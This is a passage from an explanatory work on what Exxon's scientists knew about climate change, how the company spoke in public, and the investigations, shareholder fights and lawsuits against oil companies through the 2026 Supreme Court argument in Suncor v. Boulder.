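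Some participants doubted that the tobacco strategy would carry over to fossil fuels. Daniel Yankelovich, a public-opinion researcher, thought lawsuits worked best after the public had made up its mind, and said, "The more adversarial the discourse, the more minds are going to be closed." Others cited research showing that people interpret new information to fit their existing values, so revelations about oil companies might persuade few of them. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, pointed out that people tend to underrate the risks of activities that benefit them. Glantz himself conceded that people need energy but not cigarettes.

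That last difference matters a great deal because only smokers paid the higher prices that followed the tobacco settlement, while a similar increase in energy prices would affect almost everyone.

Many participants saw the 1994 congressional hearing of tobacco executives as a turning point in public opinion. Peter Frumhoff of the Union of Concerned Scientists added that if Congress had held it earlier, the public might not have recognised so clearly that the executives were lying. If he was right, the effect of such a hearing depends on the public already knowing the truth and on witnesses being willing to deny it.

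The workshop's critics later treated it as evidence of a plot. In *Accountability for Climate Change Damages*, Bergkamp (2015) accused the movement of trying to manipulate public opinion and quoted its wish for a "narrative that creates public outrage". The quotation is accurate, although Shulman added that the aim was to expose collusion and fraud, not to demonise the industry. The participants had settled on a theory before they had the evidence. That is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the documents journalists found three years later less genuine.

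Lawyers also proposed copying the laws that had helped governments sue tobacco companies. In *From Smokes to Smokestacks* (2018), Olszynski, Mascher and Doelle imagined states and provinces facing enormous costs from a warmer climate around 2030, and suggested that legislatures could pass similar laws to recover those costs.

### What Exxon's scientists told its managers

In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's Management Committee that scientists generally agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way humans were changing the climate. The following year he updated the talk for a wider group of scientists and managers, and then wrote it up.

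Black (1978), in *The Greenhouse Effect*, reported that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm most of the earth by about 2 to 3°C, and the poles by two or three times as much. He wrote that some countries would benefit but others could lose much of their farming, and that there were five to ten years before "hard decisions regarding changes in energy strategies might become critical".

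He also gave his readers several reasons for doubt. Some biologists thought that clearing forests had released as much carbon dioxide as burning fuel. Climate models left out important processes, including most of the effects of clouds, and one respected meteorologist had asked whether climate was predictable at all. Black added that better knowledge might make the predictions more severe. He had drawn all of this from recent scientific literature and conversations with leading researchers, so a well-read outsider could have known most of what Exxon's managers learned in 1978.

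Exxon then began its own research. In an internal letter, Exxon (1978) described plans for "highly visible programs" using its tankers and drilling ships to measure how fast the ocean absorbed carbon dioxide. The phrase suggests that the company wanted scientific credibility as well as answers. From 1979 to 1982, its researchers took measurements aboard a supertanker, the Esso Atlantic. The project's budget was more than $1 million over three years, while the research division spent $300 million a year in total.

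Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels' Role in Global Warming Decades Ago*, the best account of this work, describes a team of climate modellers that Exxon assembled in 1980. By September 1982 Roger Cohen, who headed theoretical sciences at one of the company's laboratories, had reported a "clear scientific consensus" that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. He warned his superiors that publishing Exxon's results might attract press attention because of the company's main business, but said the company had an ethical duty to publish them. Exxon published the results in at least three peer-reviewed papers in 1983 and 1984.

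In 1982, Exxon circulated a briefing to its managers which stated that heading off global warming "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion" and mentioned potentially catastrophic events that might be irreversible. Exxon marked the briefing as not for distribution outside the company, and did not explain the problem in its annual reports to investors during those years.

The programme shrank in the mid-1980s, when oil prices collapsed and Exxon cut its staff. In the summer of 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that warming had begun, and politicians started to discuss limits on emissions. An internal Exxon memo from that year recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Supran, a historian of the industry, told the Senate Budget Committee that this strategy came straight out of the tobacco companies' playbook. Exxon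 also helped found the Global Climate Coalition, the lobby that BP left around 1997.

Lee Raymond, Exxon's chairman and chief executive, spoke at an oil congress in Beijing on 13 October 1997, two months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on emission cuts. He asked whether the earth was warming and whether burning fossil fuels was the cause. According to excerpts published by Climate Files, an archive of industry documents, he concluded that the case for global warming was "far from air tight". He also said it was highly unlikely that acting then instead of twenty years later would significantly affect temperatures in the middle of the 21st century.

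Raymond had access to at least as much research as John Browne of BP, who had accepted the science in his Stanford speech five months earlier. But Raymond became chief executive only in 1993, and Black's talks do not show what Raymond had read or believed twenty years later. The same lack of evidence about what executives themselves had read or believed had hindered the perjury inquiry into the tobacco chiefs.

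### The 2015 investigations and Exxon's reply

Inside Climate News, a small non-profit newsroom, published its findings in September 2015 after eight months of work. Its reporters had interviewed former Exxon employees and searched archives at the University of Texas, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere. Many of the papers were in libraries, and the people who had written them were willing to talk, so the reporters didn't need a court order or a leak like Merrell Williams's.

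On 9 October the Los Angeles Times published an investigation conducted with journalists at Columbia University. It reported that while Exxon was publicly questioning climate science, its Canadian affiliate was studying how a warmer climate would affect its Arctic operations. This was important evidence because a company that plans its engineering around warming presumably takes it seriously.

Campaigners adopted the slogan #ExxonKnew and asked for a federal investigation. The comparison with tobacco and the money involved made the story easy to understand. The Christian Science Monitor's *Exxon knew about climate change decades ago, spent $30M to discredit it* contrasted the company's early research with the $30 million it had spent to discredit climate science, about thirty times the budget for the tanker project.

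Exxon replied that the campaigners had picked out statements by a few employees to suggest the company had reached firm conclusions decades ago. Its spokesman, Richard Keil, told Inside Climate News that its scientists had always been "solidly within the mainstream" of scientific opinion. The company pointed out that the scientists had published their work openly, and it put documents on its website for people to read in full.

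Some of this reply is convincing. Black's memo does contain pages of caveats that are missing from its most quoted sentences. Exxon also did not hide its climate science in the way Philip Morris was accused of hiding Victor DeNoble's nicotine research. But a paper in the *Journal of the Atmospheric Sciences* does little to correct a chief executive's speech to the world's oil industry. If Exxon's scientists were in the mainstream, as Keil said, it is harder to explain why Raymond was outside it. The Exxon lobbyist Keith McCoy made the same distinction in a conversation that Greenpeace secretly recorded in 2021, saying the company had aggressively fought some of the science but had not hidden its own.

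The concealment model fits Exxon less well than the cigarette makers. Exxon knew of the harm and denied it in public, but most of what it knew was published in scientific journals. It is also hard to tell how much Exxon's denials delayed action, because voters and governments had their own reasons to avoid expensive fuel.

By 2015 Exxon had already changed some of what it said and did. Britain's Royal Society asked it in 2006 to stop funding groups that misrepresented climate science, and in 2008, under pressure from shareholders, Exxon said it would stop funding some of them. When the investigations appeared, Keil said that the risk of climate change "is real and warrants action".

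### Exxon sues the investigators

New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, subpoenaed Exxon in November 2015. Claude Walker, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands, also issued a subpoena, and Maura Healey of Massachusetts demanded documents in April 2016. The La Jolla participants, who had hoped for one sympathetic attorney general, now had several. In March 2016, Frumhoff and Matt Pawa, a lawyer who had also been at La Jolla, briefed a group of attorneys general before the group held a press conference with Al Gore.

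Exxon sued Walker in Texas, and he withdrew his subpoena within months. In June 2016 it sued Healey in a federal court there, and later added Schneiderman. It argued that they were violating its right to free speech by using their offices to punish it for its opinions on climate policy, and it cited the La Jolla workshop as the origin of the plan. The judge allowed Exxon to look for evidence that Healey had acted in bad faith, but later moved the case to New York. Judge Valerie Caproni dismissed it there in March 2018 because she found the allegations implausible.

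In January 2018 Exxon also asked a Texas state court for permission to question Pawa under oath, along with officials from California cities and counties that had sued oil companies over climate damage. A Texas appeals court ruled in 2020 that the state's courts had no authority over Pawa or the officials.

The attorneys general had clearly worked with campaigners, and Exxon was entitled to object to that in public. But officials often begin investigations after hearing from people with an interest in the outcome, and Exxon could not show that these attorneys general lacked grounds. Its lawsuits mainly delayed the inquiries and made them more expensive, and did not stop New York from taking the company to trial in 2019. The tobacco companies had used similar methods more successfully against smokers, because a sick smoker's lawyer, unlike a state, usually couldn't afford years of litigation.

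### How accurate Exxon's projections were

In January 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes published *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, which tested the company's forecasts against what had happened. They collected 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 usable projections of global temperature. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

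The researchers first compared the predicted warming per decade with the observed warming. They counted a projection as accurate if the uncertainties in both figures could explain the difference.

A forecast can fail this test because its authors misjudged how much fuel people would burn, even if they understood the climate. So the second test compared warming with the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts. The researchers calculated

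implied warming from a doubling = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing.

Suppose a scientist predicted that 2 watts per square meter of extra forcing would cause 1°C of warming, which implies 1.85°C for a doubling of CO2. If forcing actually rose by only 1.5 watts and temperature by 0.75°C, those observations would also imply 1.85°C per doubling. The scientist would have overestimated emissions but correctly estimated how much warming a given forcing causes.

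On the first test, 10 of the 16 projections were accurate, or 63 percent. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 were accurate, or 83 percent. News reports quoted these results as "63 to 83 percent." On the second test, 75 percent were accurate by either counting method.

The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no change. If a forecast of no change would have been off by 0.6°C and the projection was off by 0.2°C, the score is about 67 percent. That was also the average for all 16 projections, compared with 69 percent for independent academic and government models. Exxon's projections predicted an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the independent ones 0.19°C.

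These results support the study's main conclusion that Exxon knew about as much as academic and government scientists. The pass rate alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a forecast with wide error bars passes more easily than a precise one. The least accurate projection was the earliest, a graph that Black had borrowed from other researchers. It predicted too much warming, so the accuracy of its numbers does little to explain why Black's briefing is famous.

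The comparison with the company's public statements is more damaging.

| Subject | What Exxon's scientists had reported | What the company or its chief executive said in public |
|---|---|---|
| A coming ice age | In 1977, that carbon dioxide would make the earth unusually warm | In 1997 Raymond said that "prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s |
| When people could detect human-caused warming | Around 2000, give or take five years, in reports from 1979 to 1985 | In 2004, that uncertainties still limited any objective measure of the human role |
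| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million instead of 450 | About 1.3°C more warming, in a 1982 projection | In 2015 Rex Tillerson said "we do not really know", because the models "simply are not that good" |

An honest executive could distrust a model from 1982, but by the time Tillerson, Raymond's successor, spoke, observed temperatures had stayed close to such models' predictions for more than thirty years. Exxon's scientists had also never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen at all.

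The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) quotes Supran calling the result the "nail-in-the-coffin" of Exxon's claim that critics had falsely accused it. Exxon maintained that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" reach the wrong conclusions. Supran and Oreskes disclosed that they had advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, which supported the campaign, had helped pay for the work of Supran and colleagues. Their interest in the result matters less than it would for an interview or a memoir, because other researchers can check the calculations against published documents.

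### Four oil chiefs under oath

The House Oversight Committee questioned industry leaders on 28 October 2021, as part of an investigation into what it called a "coordinated effort to spread disinformation". The witnesses were Darren Woods of Exxon, Michael Wirth of Chevron, David Lawler of BP America and Gretchen Watkins of Shell's US subsidiary, along with the heads of the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce. The committee's Democrats openly compared the hearing to the 1994 tobacco hearing.

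Unlike the tobacco chiefs, all four oil chiefs accepted the science, agreeing that climate change is real and that burning fossil fuels contributes to it. But they denied that their companies had spread disinformation. When members read out Raymond's old statements, Woods said that Exxon's position had developed along with the science. The committee's chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, asked the executives to promise to stop spending money to oppose efforts to cut emissions, but none of them made that promise.

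The witnesses also appeared by video link, so there was no photograph to match the one from 1994. But the committee's bigger problem was that no witness gave a plainly false answer. By 2021 most viewers would have recognised a denial of climate change as false, just as Frumhoff thought the public had recognised the tobacco chiefs' denials. But the witnesses did not need to deny it. They could admit the harm, defend their predecessors and promise to be part of the solution.

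Maloney therefore subpoenaed all six organisations for documents within a week. The committee complained that the companies withheld or blacked out many important papers, but it published a selection in September and December 2022. In one, Shell told its staff not to suggest that reaching net zero emissions was a company target. Others showed that Exxon had asked an industry group to remove a reference to the Paris climate agreement from a joint statement, for fear of committing itself to lobby for the agreement's goals. The papers were embarrassing because they concerned current policy rather than the science of the 1970s, but none was as stark as Brown & Williamson's 1963 memo on nicotine.

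Republicans won control of the House in November 2022, and the committee's investigation ended. Its Democratic members continued the work with the Democratic-controlled Senate Budget Committee, and the two groups published a joint staff report on 30 April 2024. They concluded that the industry had moved from denying climate science to "doublespeak", endorsing climate goals in public while privately doubting or opposing them. The report included papers in which BP staff questioned whether building more gas plants was compatible with those goals, although the company promoted gas as a cleaner fuel.

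This accusation differs from the original #ExxonKnew charge. It is that companies made promises they did not expect to keep, which could be true even if every executive had always told the truth about the science. It is also harder to prove, because companies can change their plans honestly and an internal email may express only one employee's opinion. In May 2024 the leading Democrats on both committees asked the Justice Department to investigate. The department had announced no charges by the end of the year.

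### Engine No. 1 and Exxon's board

The most direct challenge to Exxon's management came from investors. Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund that owned about 0.02 percent of Exxon, nominated four candidates for the company's twelve-member board. Woods and the board opposed them. At the annual meeting on 26 May 2021, with support from some of the largest fund managers, shareholders elected three of them: Gregory Goff, Kaisa Hietala and Alexander Karsner.

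Exxon's finances had a lot to do with the result. It had lost $22 billion in 2020, its debts had grown, and its returns had trailed its competitors' for years. Engine No. 1 argued that the directors had too little experience in energy and no credible plan for a world that would use less oil. An investor could vote for its candidates without caring what Exxon had known in 1977. Few investors would have supported them if Exxon had been as profitable as it became a year later.

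The new directors did not replace Woods, and Engine No. 1 had not asked Exxon to stop producing oil. But in late 2021 Exxon promised to spend $15 billion over six years on lower-emission projects such as carbon capture, and it later raised this to more than $20 billion. In January 2022 it set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. Like BP's earlier target, the goal left out emissions from the fuel that customers burn.

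The company's total capital spending rose much more, from about $17 billion in 2021 to about $28 billion in 2024. Twenty billion dollars over six years is $3.3 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of the 2024 total. Output rose from about 3.7 million barrels of oil and gas a day in 2021 to about 4.3 million in 2024. Exxon completed its purchase of Pioneer, a large Texas producer, for about $60 billion that year, so, as with BP's acquisitions, some of the increase was oil that the acquired company had already been producing. But these figures provide no evidence that the vote reduced the harm Exxon's products do.

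Exxon also became less tolerant of shareholders who wanted it to go further. In January 2024 it sued Arjuna Capital and Follow This, two investors that had proposed a resolution for faster emission cuts. They withdrew the resolution, but Exxon continued the suit until June, when a judge dismissed it because Arjuna had promised not to submit similar proposals again. Some large pension funds objected to the lawsuit and voted against Exxon's directors at the annual meeting that May, but the other shareholders re-elected them all.

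## Climate lawsuits against oil companies, 2017–2026

American cities and counties began suing oil companies over climate damage in July 2017, and by late 2026 none had won a judgment or a settlement. By contrast, the large tobacco companies agreed to pay every American state within five years of the first state's lawsuit. The cities and counties started with an advantage that the states suing tobacco companies lacked, because journalists had already published Exxon's early climate research. That research is evidence of what the companies knew, but judges have spent most of nine years on the preliminary question of whether state courts may hear these cases.

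### The suits and what they claim

Published counts of the suits range from about two dozen to about 60. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) refers to more than two dozen claims whose survival could depend on a case brought by Boulder, Colorado. According to *The Hidden Tax On Your Energy Bill That No One Voted For* (Isaac), which attacks the litigation, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that cities, counties and states had filed roughly 60 similar suits. The larger figure probably includes suits that judges have already dismissed. About a dozen of the plaintiffs are states, beginning with Rhode Island in 2018, and most of the others are cities and counties.

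At least one of these suits is still moving, although Isaac also writes that all of them are effectively on hold until the Supreme Court rules. In that suit, two Native American tribes in Washington State accuse oil companies of playing down the dangers of fossil fuels for decades. *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case* (Adlin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the companies lost a bid for quick review of a trial court's refusal to dismiss the case.

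The complaints combine several legal theories. The Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment, conspiracy and a breach of Colorado's consumer-protection law. Nuisance and trespass concern physical damage, such as floods and fires on public land. The unjust enrichment claim is that the companies kept profits while leaving others to pay for the harm. The consumer-protection claim concerns deception and depends most directly on what the companies knew and said.

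A city that sues for climate damage can ask for the cost of flood defences and firefighting, but it has to connect a company's fuel to a local disaster, and its case looks like an attempt to control emissions. A deception claim avoids much of that difficulty, but consumer-protection laws typically provide for fines and refunds, which may come to far less than the cost of adapting a city to a warmer climate. Boulder and many other plaintiffs have therefore made both claims, arguing that the deception led people to burn more fuel than they otherwise would have.

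### The dispute over which court should decide

The governments usually file in state courts, as the tobacco states did, and the companies then try to move the cases to federal court, because a climate suit will probably fail if a judge decides that only federal law can govern it. In 2011 the Supreme Court held in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, had displaced federal nuisance suits over greenhouse gas emissions.

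New York City sued five oil companies in federal court in 2018 for nuisance and trespass. A judge dismissed the case, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal in 2021. The other governments suing oil companies fought to stay in state courts, and federal appeals courts mostly agreed with them. Boulder sued in 2018, but it wasn't clear that its case belonged in a Colorado court until the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in 2023.

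The companies then argued in state court that federal law blocked the claims there too. State judges have reached different conclusions. Hawaii's supreme court let Honolulu's suit go ahead in 2023, while a Maryland judge dismissed Baltimore's the following year. In May 2025 Colorado's supreme court ruled for Boulder, allowing the case to proceed to discovery after seven years.

The years spent arguing about jurisdiction matter because the tobacco companies settled only after discovery. Most of the published Exxon papers are old, and the evidence is thinnest on what the company's executives read and said privately. Discovery might produce later papers that show this. Even an oil company that expects to lose before a jury has good reason to argue about jurisdiction for as long as it can.

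New York State tried to avoid the courts' doubts by passing a law instead. Its Climate Change Superfund Act of 2024 required companies responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions between 2000 and 2024 to pay shares of $75 billion in proportion to those emissions, whether or not they had deceived anyone. Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* reports that two federal judges struck the law down, on 31 August and 23 September 2026, both relying on the Second Circuit's decision against New York City. The state had argued that it was seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating. The first judge answered that the payments still depended on activity that may be subject only to federal regulation, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026). The state appealed in October.

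Michigan instead sued the major oil companies under antitrust law, accusing them of conspiring to suppress renewable energy. A federal judge dismissed that case too, in September 2026.

### New York v. Exxon

New York State did get Exxon to trial. Its attorney general had begun investigating after the stories about Exxon's early research, but his successor filed a complaint about what the company had told shareholders. *People of the State of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*, filed in October 2018, accused Exxon of misleading them about how it planned for future climate regulation. Most of the disputed statements dated from 2013 to 2016.

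Under this theory, the state didn't have to link Exxon's fuel to any flood or fire, and nobody doubted that a New York court could hear a securities case. The Martin Act, New York's securities law, also lets the attorney general win without proving that a company meant to deceive or that any investor relied on what it said.

Exxon used two estimates of what climate policy would cost. It published the first, called a "proxy cost of carbon", and used it to forecast world demand for oil and gas. For this estimate, Exxon assumed that by 2040 rich countries' policies would be equivalent to charging about $80 for each ton of carbon dioxide. The second was an internal estimate, generally lower, of what a particular project would have to pay for its own emissions. The state said Exxon had led investors to believe the two were the same.

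Suppose an oil-sands project in Canada will emit a million tons a year. At $80 a ton, carbon charges would cost it $80 million a year. If planners instead expect the local government to charge an average of $10, the cost is $10 million, and the project looks $70 million a year more profitable. New York argued that Exxon had promised investors something like the $80 calculation. Exxon replied that the $80 already affected every project by lowering the oil price planners assumed, and that charging it again to a project in a province with a much lower tax would be wrong.

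New York initially claimed that Rex Tillerson, Exxon's chief executive until the end of 2016, led the scheme, which he denied under oath. He testified that the company wanted the proxy cost to capture "the broadest strategic impacts at a macro level", while local staff used their own best estimate of what a project would pay. Alberta taxed only a percentage of emissions, and Tillerson did not expect its government to put the oil sands out of business. Unlike the tobacco chiefs, who had testified in 1994 about their beliefs, Tillerson answered questions about how a planning system worked. The company's manuals were in evidence and largely supported his account.

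On the last day of the trial, the state dropped its two fraud claims, the ones that required proof of intent, without explanation. *Exxon wins climate change lawsuit* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) calls them the most damning of the four claims. Exxon objected to the withdrawal because it wanted the judge to rule on them.

Judge Barry Ostrager heard the case without a jury and rejected the two remaining claims on 10 December 2019, after twelve days of trial and eighteen witnesses (Ostrager, 2019, *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*). He found that Exxon's reports had treated the two costs as separate, and noted that the state had conceded before any testimony that they were different measures. He believed all ten current and former Exxon employees who testified. The state's first witness, Natasha Lamb of the investment firm Arjuna Capital, said Exxon had acted in good faith when it published the reports.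 Four years after the trial, Exxon sued Arjuna over a shareholder resolution.

Ostrager also held that the statements were not material, meaning they would not have mattered to a reasonable investor. Nobody had shown that the reports moved the share price when Exxon published them in 2014, and he thought no such investor would act on guesses about costs twenty or thirty years away. The state had put the harm to investors at up to $1.6 billion, according to Manila Bulletin's *New York judge sides with Exxon Mobil in climate fraud case* (2019), but Ostrager would have awarded nothing.

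This is the more doubtful part of the ruling. A pension fund may hold Exxon shares for decades, and it votes on the company's directors, so it could reasonably care about 2040. But the state would have lost even if Ostrager had agreed, because he found that the statements weren't misleading.

The judge wrote, "This is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case," and did not absolve Exxon of responsibility for contributing to climate change through its emissions. He also did not consider whether Exxon had deceived the public about climate science, because the state hadn't asked him to. A month later, Exxon's lawyers at Paul, Weiss nevertheless told another court in a letter that the verdict had exonerated the company on every claim (*Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey*, 2020). They added that New York had declined to appeal.

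New York had investigated Exxon for three and a half years and obtained millions of pages of documents. By choosing a claim it could bring to trial quickly, the state made the most famous evidence against the company almost irrelevant. Massachusetts sued in the same month as the New York trial and also alleged that the company had deceived consumers, which makes Exxon's history more relevant.

### Suncor v. Boulder

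The city and county of Boulder sued Exxon and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018. They want the companies to pay part of the cost of floods, drought and wildfires, which they say the companies made worse while misleading the public about the danger. Three years later the Marshall Fire destroyed nearly 1,100 homes in the county.

The Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to review the ruling that let the case go ahead, and heard arguments on 5 October. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, argued that federal law preempts the suit because the Constitution, the Clean Air Act and the Court's own precedents make air pollution that crosses state borders a federal matter. In his view, a large damages award would make oil companies sell less fuel everywhere, so a Colorado jury would be setting energy policy for the world. The Trump administration supported him.

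Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the companies could keep producing as much oil as they liked if they told customers the truth and paid for some of the damage. He also pointed out that states often apply their law to conduct elsewhere. If somebody in California releases a computer virus that causes damage in Colorado, the victims can sue under Colorado law. Shanmugam conceded to Chief Justice John Roberts that such suits are sometimes possible.

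Boulder's deception claim could survive under the reasoning of *Cipollone*, which let smokers sue over lies even where federal law blocked claims about warnings. But *Cipollone* interpreted a clause about cigarette advertising in one federal law, and the Clean Air Act has no clause about oil companies' advertising. The justices therefore had to work from older pollution cases, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh described as a "wall of precedent" in the companies' favour, according to The Pulse of NH's *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers*.

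Shanmugam told the justices that Boulder could sue him for filling up his car on his next visit to Colorado. The example works against the nuisance claim, which concerns emissions themselves, but not against the deception claim, since a driver buying petrol hasn't misled anybody. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* reports that even some liberal justices asked whether punishing deceptive marketing would have the same effect as ordering a cut in emissions. Their question was reasonable, because Boulder measures its losses by the damage from warming, and most of that warming comes from fuel burned outside Colorado.

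Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with the states' suits against tobacco companies and opioid makers, saying, "This is Chapter 3." Shanmugam answered, "This is a different book," arguing that the harm was spread across the country and the world. Boston 25 News reported the exchange in *Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits*.

Kagan was right that the accusation is the same in all three kinds of case: companies sold a dangerous product nationwide and misled people about it. But Shanmugam had the better argument about the damage. Mississippi sued over the medical bills of people who had smoked cigarettes, and could estimate the cost from its own records. Boulder has to show that deception led people around the world to burn more fuel, that the extra fuel made fires and floods worse, and that two companies owe a particular share. That is a reason to expect a difficult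 trial, but less obviously a reason to forbid one, since no jury ever tested the states' calculations about tobacco either.

The Court may not decide any of this. When it took the case, it told the parties in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) to also argue whether it had jurisdiction. It can normally review only a state court's final judgment, and Boulder's suit has not gone to trial. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the review "sort of premature". Shanmugam wanted the Court to rule now because new suits were arriving every week, each seeking billions of dollars.

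Justice Samuel Alito did not take part, having withdrawn a week earlier without explanation after critics objected that he owned shares in oil companies. With eight justices left, Boulder needs only four votes, because a tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

| If the Supreme Court | Boulder's case | Similar suits |
|---|---|---|
| Splits 4–4 | Continues in Colorado | State courts go on deciding for themselves |
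| Finds that it lacks jurisdiction for now | Continues, and may return after a final judgment | The same |
| Rules that federal law does not block the claims | Continues in Colorado | In a much stronger position |
| Blocks claims about emissions but not deception | Continues in part | Consumer-protection claims the most likely to survive |
| Rules that federal law blocks all the claims | Ends | Most probably end |

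Reporters disagreed about the likely result. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) suggested that a majority doubted Boulder's case, while Grist (2026) reported no clear sign either way. The justices had not ruled by early December 2026 and may take until the end of June 2027.

### Attempts to hold individuals responsible

Nearly all the climate suits name companies, not the people who ran them. But investors who sued Exxon in Texas in 2016 also named Tillerson, over allegations that overlapped with New York's, and in 2018 a federal judge let the claims against him go ahead. The investors face a harder test than New York did because federal securities law requires them to prove that he misled them intentionally or recklessly.

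In Britain the environmental law charity ClientEarth sued Shell's entire board in February 2023. The High Court's *ClientEarth -v- Shell* (2023) lists eleven directors as defendants, including the chairman, Andrew Mackenzie, and the chief executive, Wael Sawan. ClientEarth used its 27 Shell shares to bring a derivative claim, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. Pension funds and other investors holding about 12 million of Shell's roughly 7 billion shares supported the claim.

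ClientEarth argued that the directors had broken their legal duties to Shell because their climate plan was inadequate. It also said they were failing to comply with a Dutch court's 2021 order that Shell reduce its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. ClientEarth asked for a court declaration and an order to adopt a better plan, but didn't seek damages from the directors.

In England, a shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue a derivative claim, which is a lawsuit brought on the company's behalf. In May 2023, after reading the papers, Mr Justice Trower refused to let ClientEarth continue its climate claim against Shell's directors, and he refused again in July after a hearing. Hogan Lovells' *English Court denies permission for ClientEarth climate claim against Shell directors* (2023) explains that ClientEarth had not shown even an apparent breach of duty, and that the judge saw substance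 in Shell's complaint of an ulterior motive. According to Law Gazette, he also held that courts are "ill-equipped" to take over business decisions and that unhappy shareholders should use the company's general meeting. Law Gazette judged such attempts to sue directors "dead in the water". The Court of Appeal refused to hear the case that November.

ClientEarth's motive was fairly clear, but the more basic problem with its claim was that directors owe these duties to their company. A director who harms the public while making money for shareholders hasn't necessarily broken them, so ClientEarth had to argue that Shell's plan was bad for Shell. That was difficult in 2023, a year after the company had made record profits from oil and gas.

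David Arkush, who runs the climate programme at the American advocacy group Public Citizen, and Donald Braman, a law professor, argue in *Climate Homicide* (2024) that prosecutors could charge oil companies with several kinds of homicide, including reckless manslaughter. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk to life. Exxon's old memos would be central to such a trial because they are evidence that the company knew of the risk. In 2024 Public Citizen applied the argument to a heatwave that killed hundreds of people around Phoenix, Arizona, in July 2023.

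Critics object first to the causal link. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that one company's conduct caused a particular death. But the company sold only a small share of the world's fuel, its customers burned it, and the victim may also have been ill or lacked air conditioning. Arkush and Braman answer that criminal law can hold someone responsible for contributing to a death that had several causes.

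The objection that selling fuel was legal is harder to answer. Governments licensed the wells, taxed the petrol and ran their own vehicles on it. A jury deciding whether a risk was unjustifiable would also have to consider how much people needed the energy. Arkush and Braman respond that nobody needed the deception. But a prosecutor who relied on this argument would have to prove that the deception caused deaths, and the deception is further removed from the heatwave than the fuel is.

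A company can be guilty of homicide when its conduct leads directly to deaths. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained power line started a wildfire. It paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged none of its executives. No prosecutor appears to have filed a homicide charge over climate change.

### Share prices and climate plans

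The lawsuits cost the companies something even when they lead to no payment. Misato Sato, an economist at the London School of Economics, and her colleagues measured this in *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (2023), which covers 108 climate lawsuits against 98 American and European companies between 2005 and 2021. For each filing or court decision, they compared the change in the company's share price with the change they would have expected from the movement of the wider market.

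A company's value was on average 0.41 percent lower than predicted after a new suit or an unfavourable ruling. For the largest fossil-fuel producers, the gap was 0.57 percent after a filing and 1.5 percent after an unfavourable ruling. A $400 billion company would lose about $2.3 billion after a filing and $6 billion after an unfavourable ruling.

Those are large sums, but changes in the oil price often move an oil company's shares by more than 1 percent in a day. The study also covers only short periods around each event, so it can't establish whether the losses last. It suggests that investors take the suits seriously as a financial risk, but it doesn't show whether managers then produce less oil.

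BP and Shell, the two European companies that had promised the most, went back on their commitments as the number of lawsuits grew. In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. It reduced the planned cut to 25 percent in February 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025. It also raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year. Shell had expected its oil production to fall by 1 or 2 percent a year, but in June 2023 it decided to hold production steady until 2030. In March 2024 it weakened one target for carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of energy it sells, and dropped another.

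Investors probably influenced these decisions more than judges did. Oil and gas prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and American companies that had promised less were worth more relative to their profits. Elliott Management, a hedge fund known for forcing changes at companies, had built a large stake in BP before the 2025 announcement. Engine No. 1's victory at Exxon in 2021 had encouraged campaigners to think shareholders would push oil companies towards cleaner energy, but at BP shareholders pushed away from it.

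A court had ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent. Shell appealed, and in November 2024 a Dutch appeals court overturned the order. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but found no legal basis for a specific percentage.

Litigation may discourage companies from making climate promises, since a broken promise is useful evidence for a deception claim. In June 2024, when Canada passed a law against unproven environmental claims, an alliance of oil-sands producers removed almost everything from its website, though the law did not change how much oil the companies produced.

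### The industry's bid for immunity

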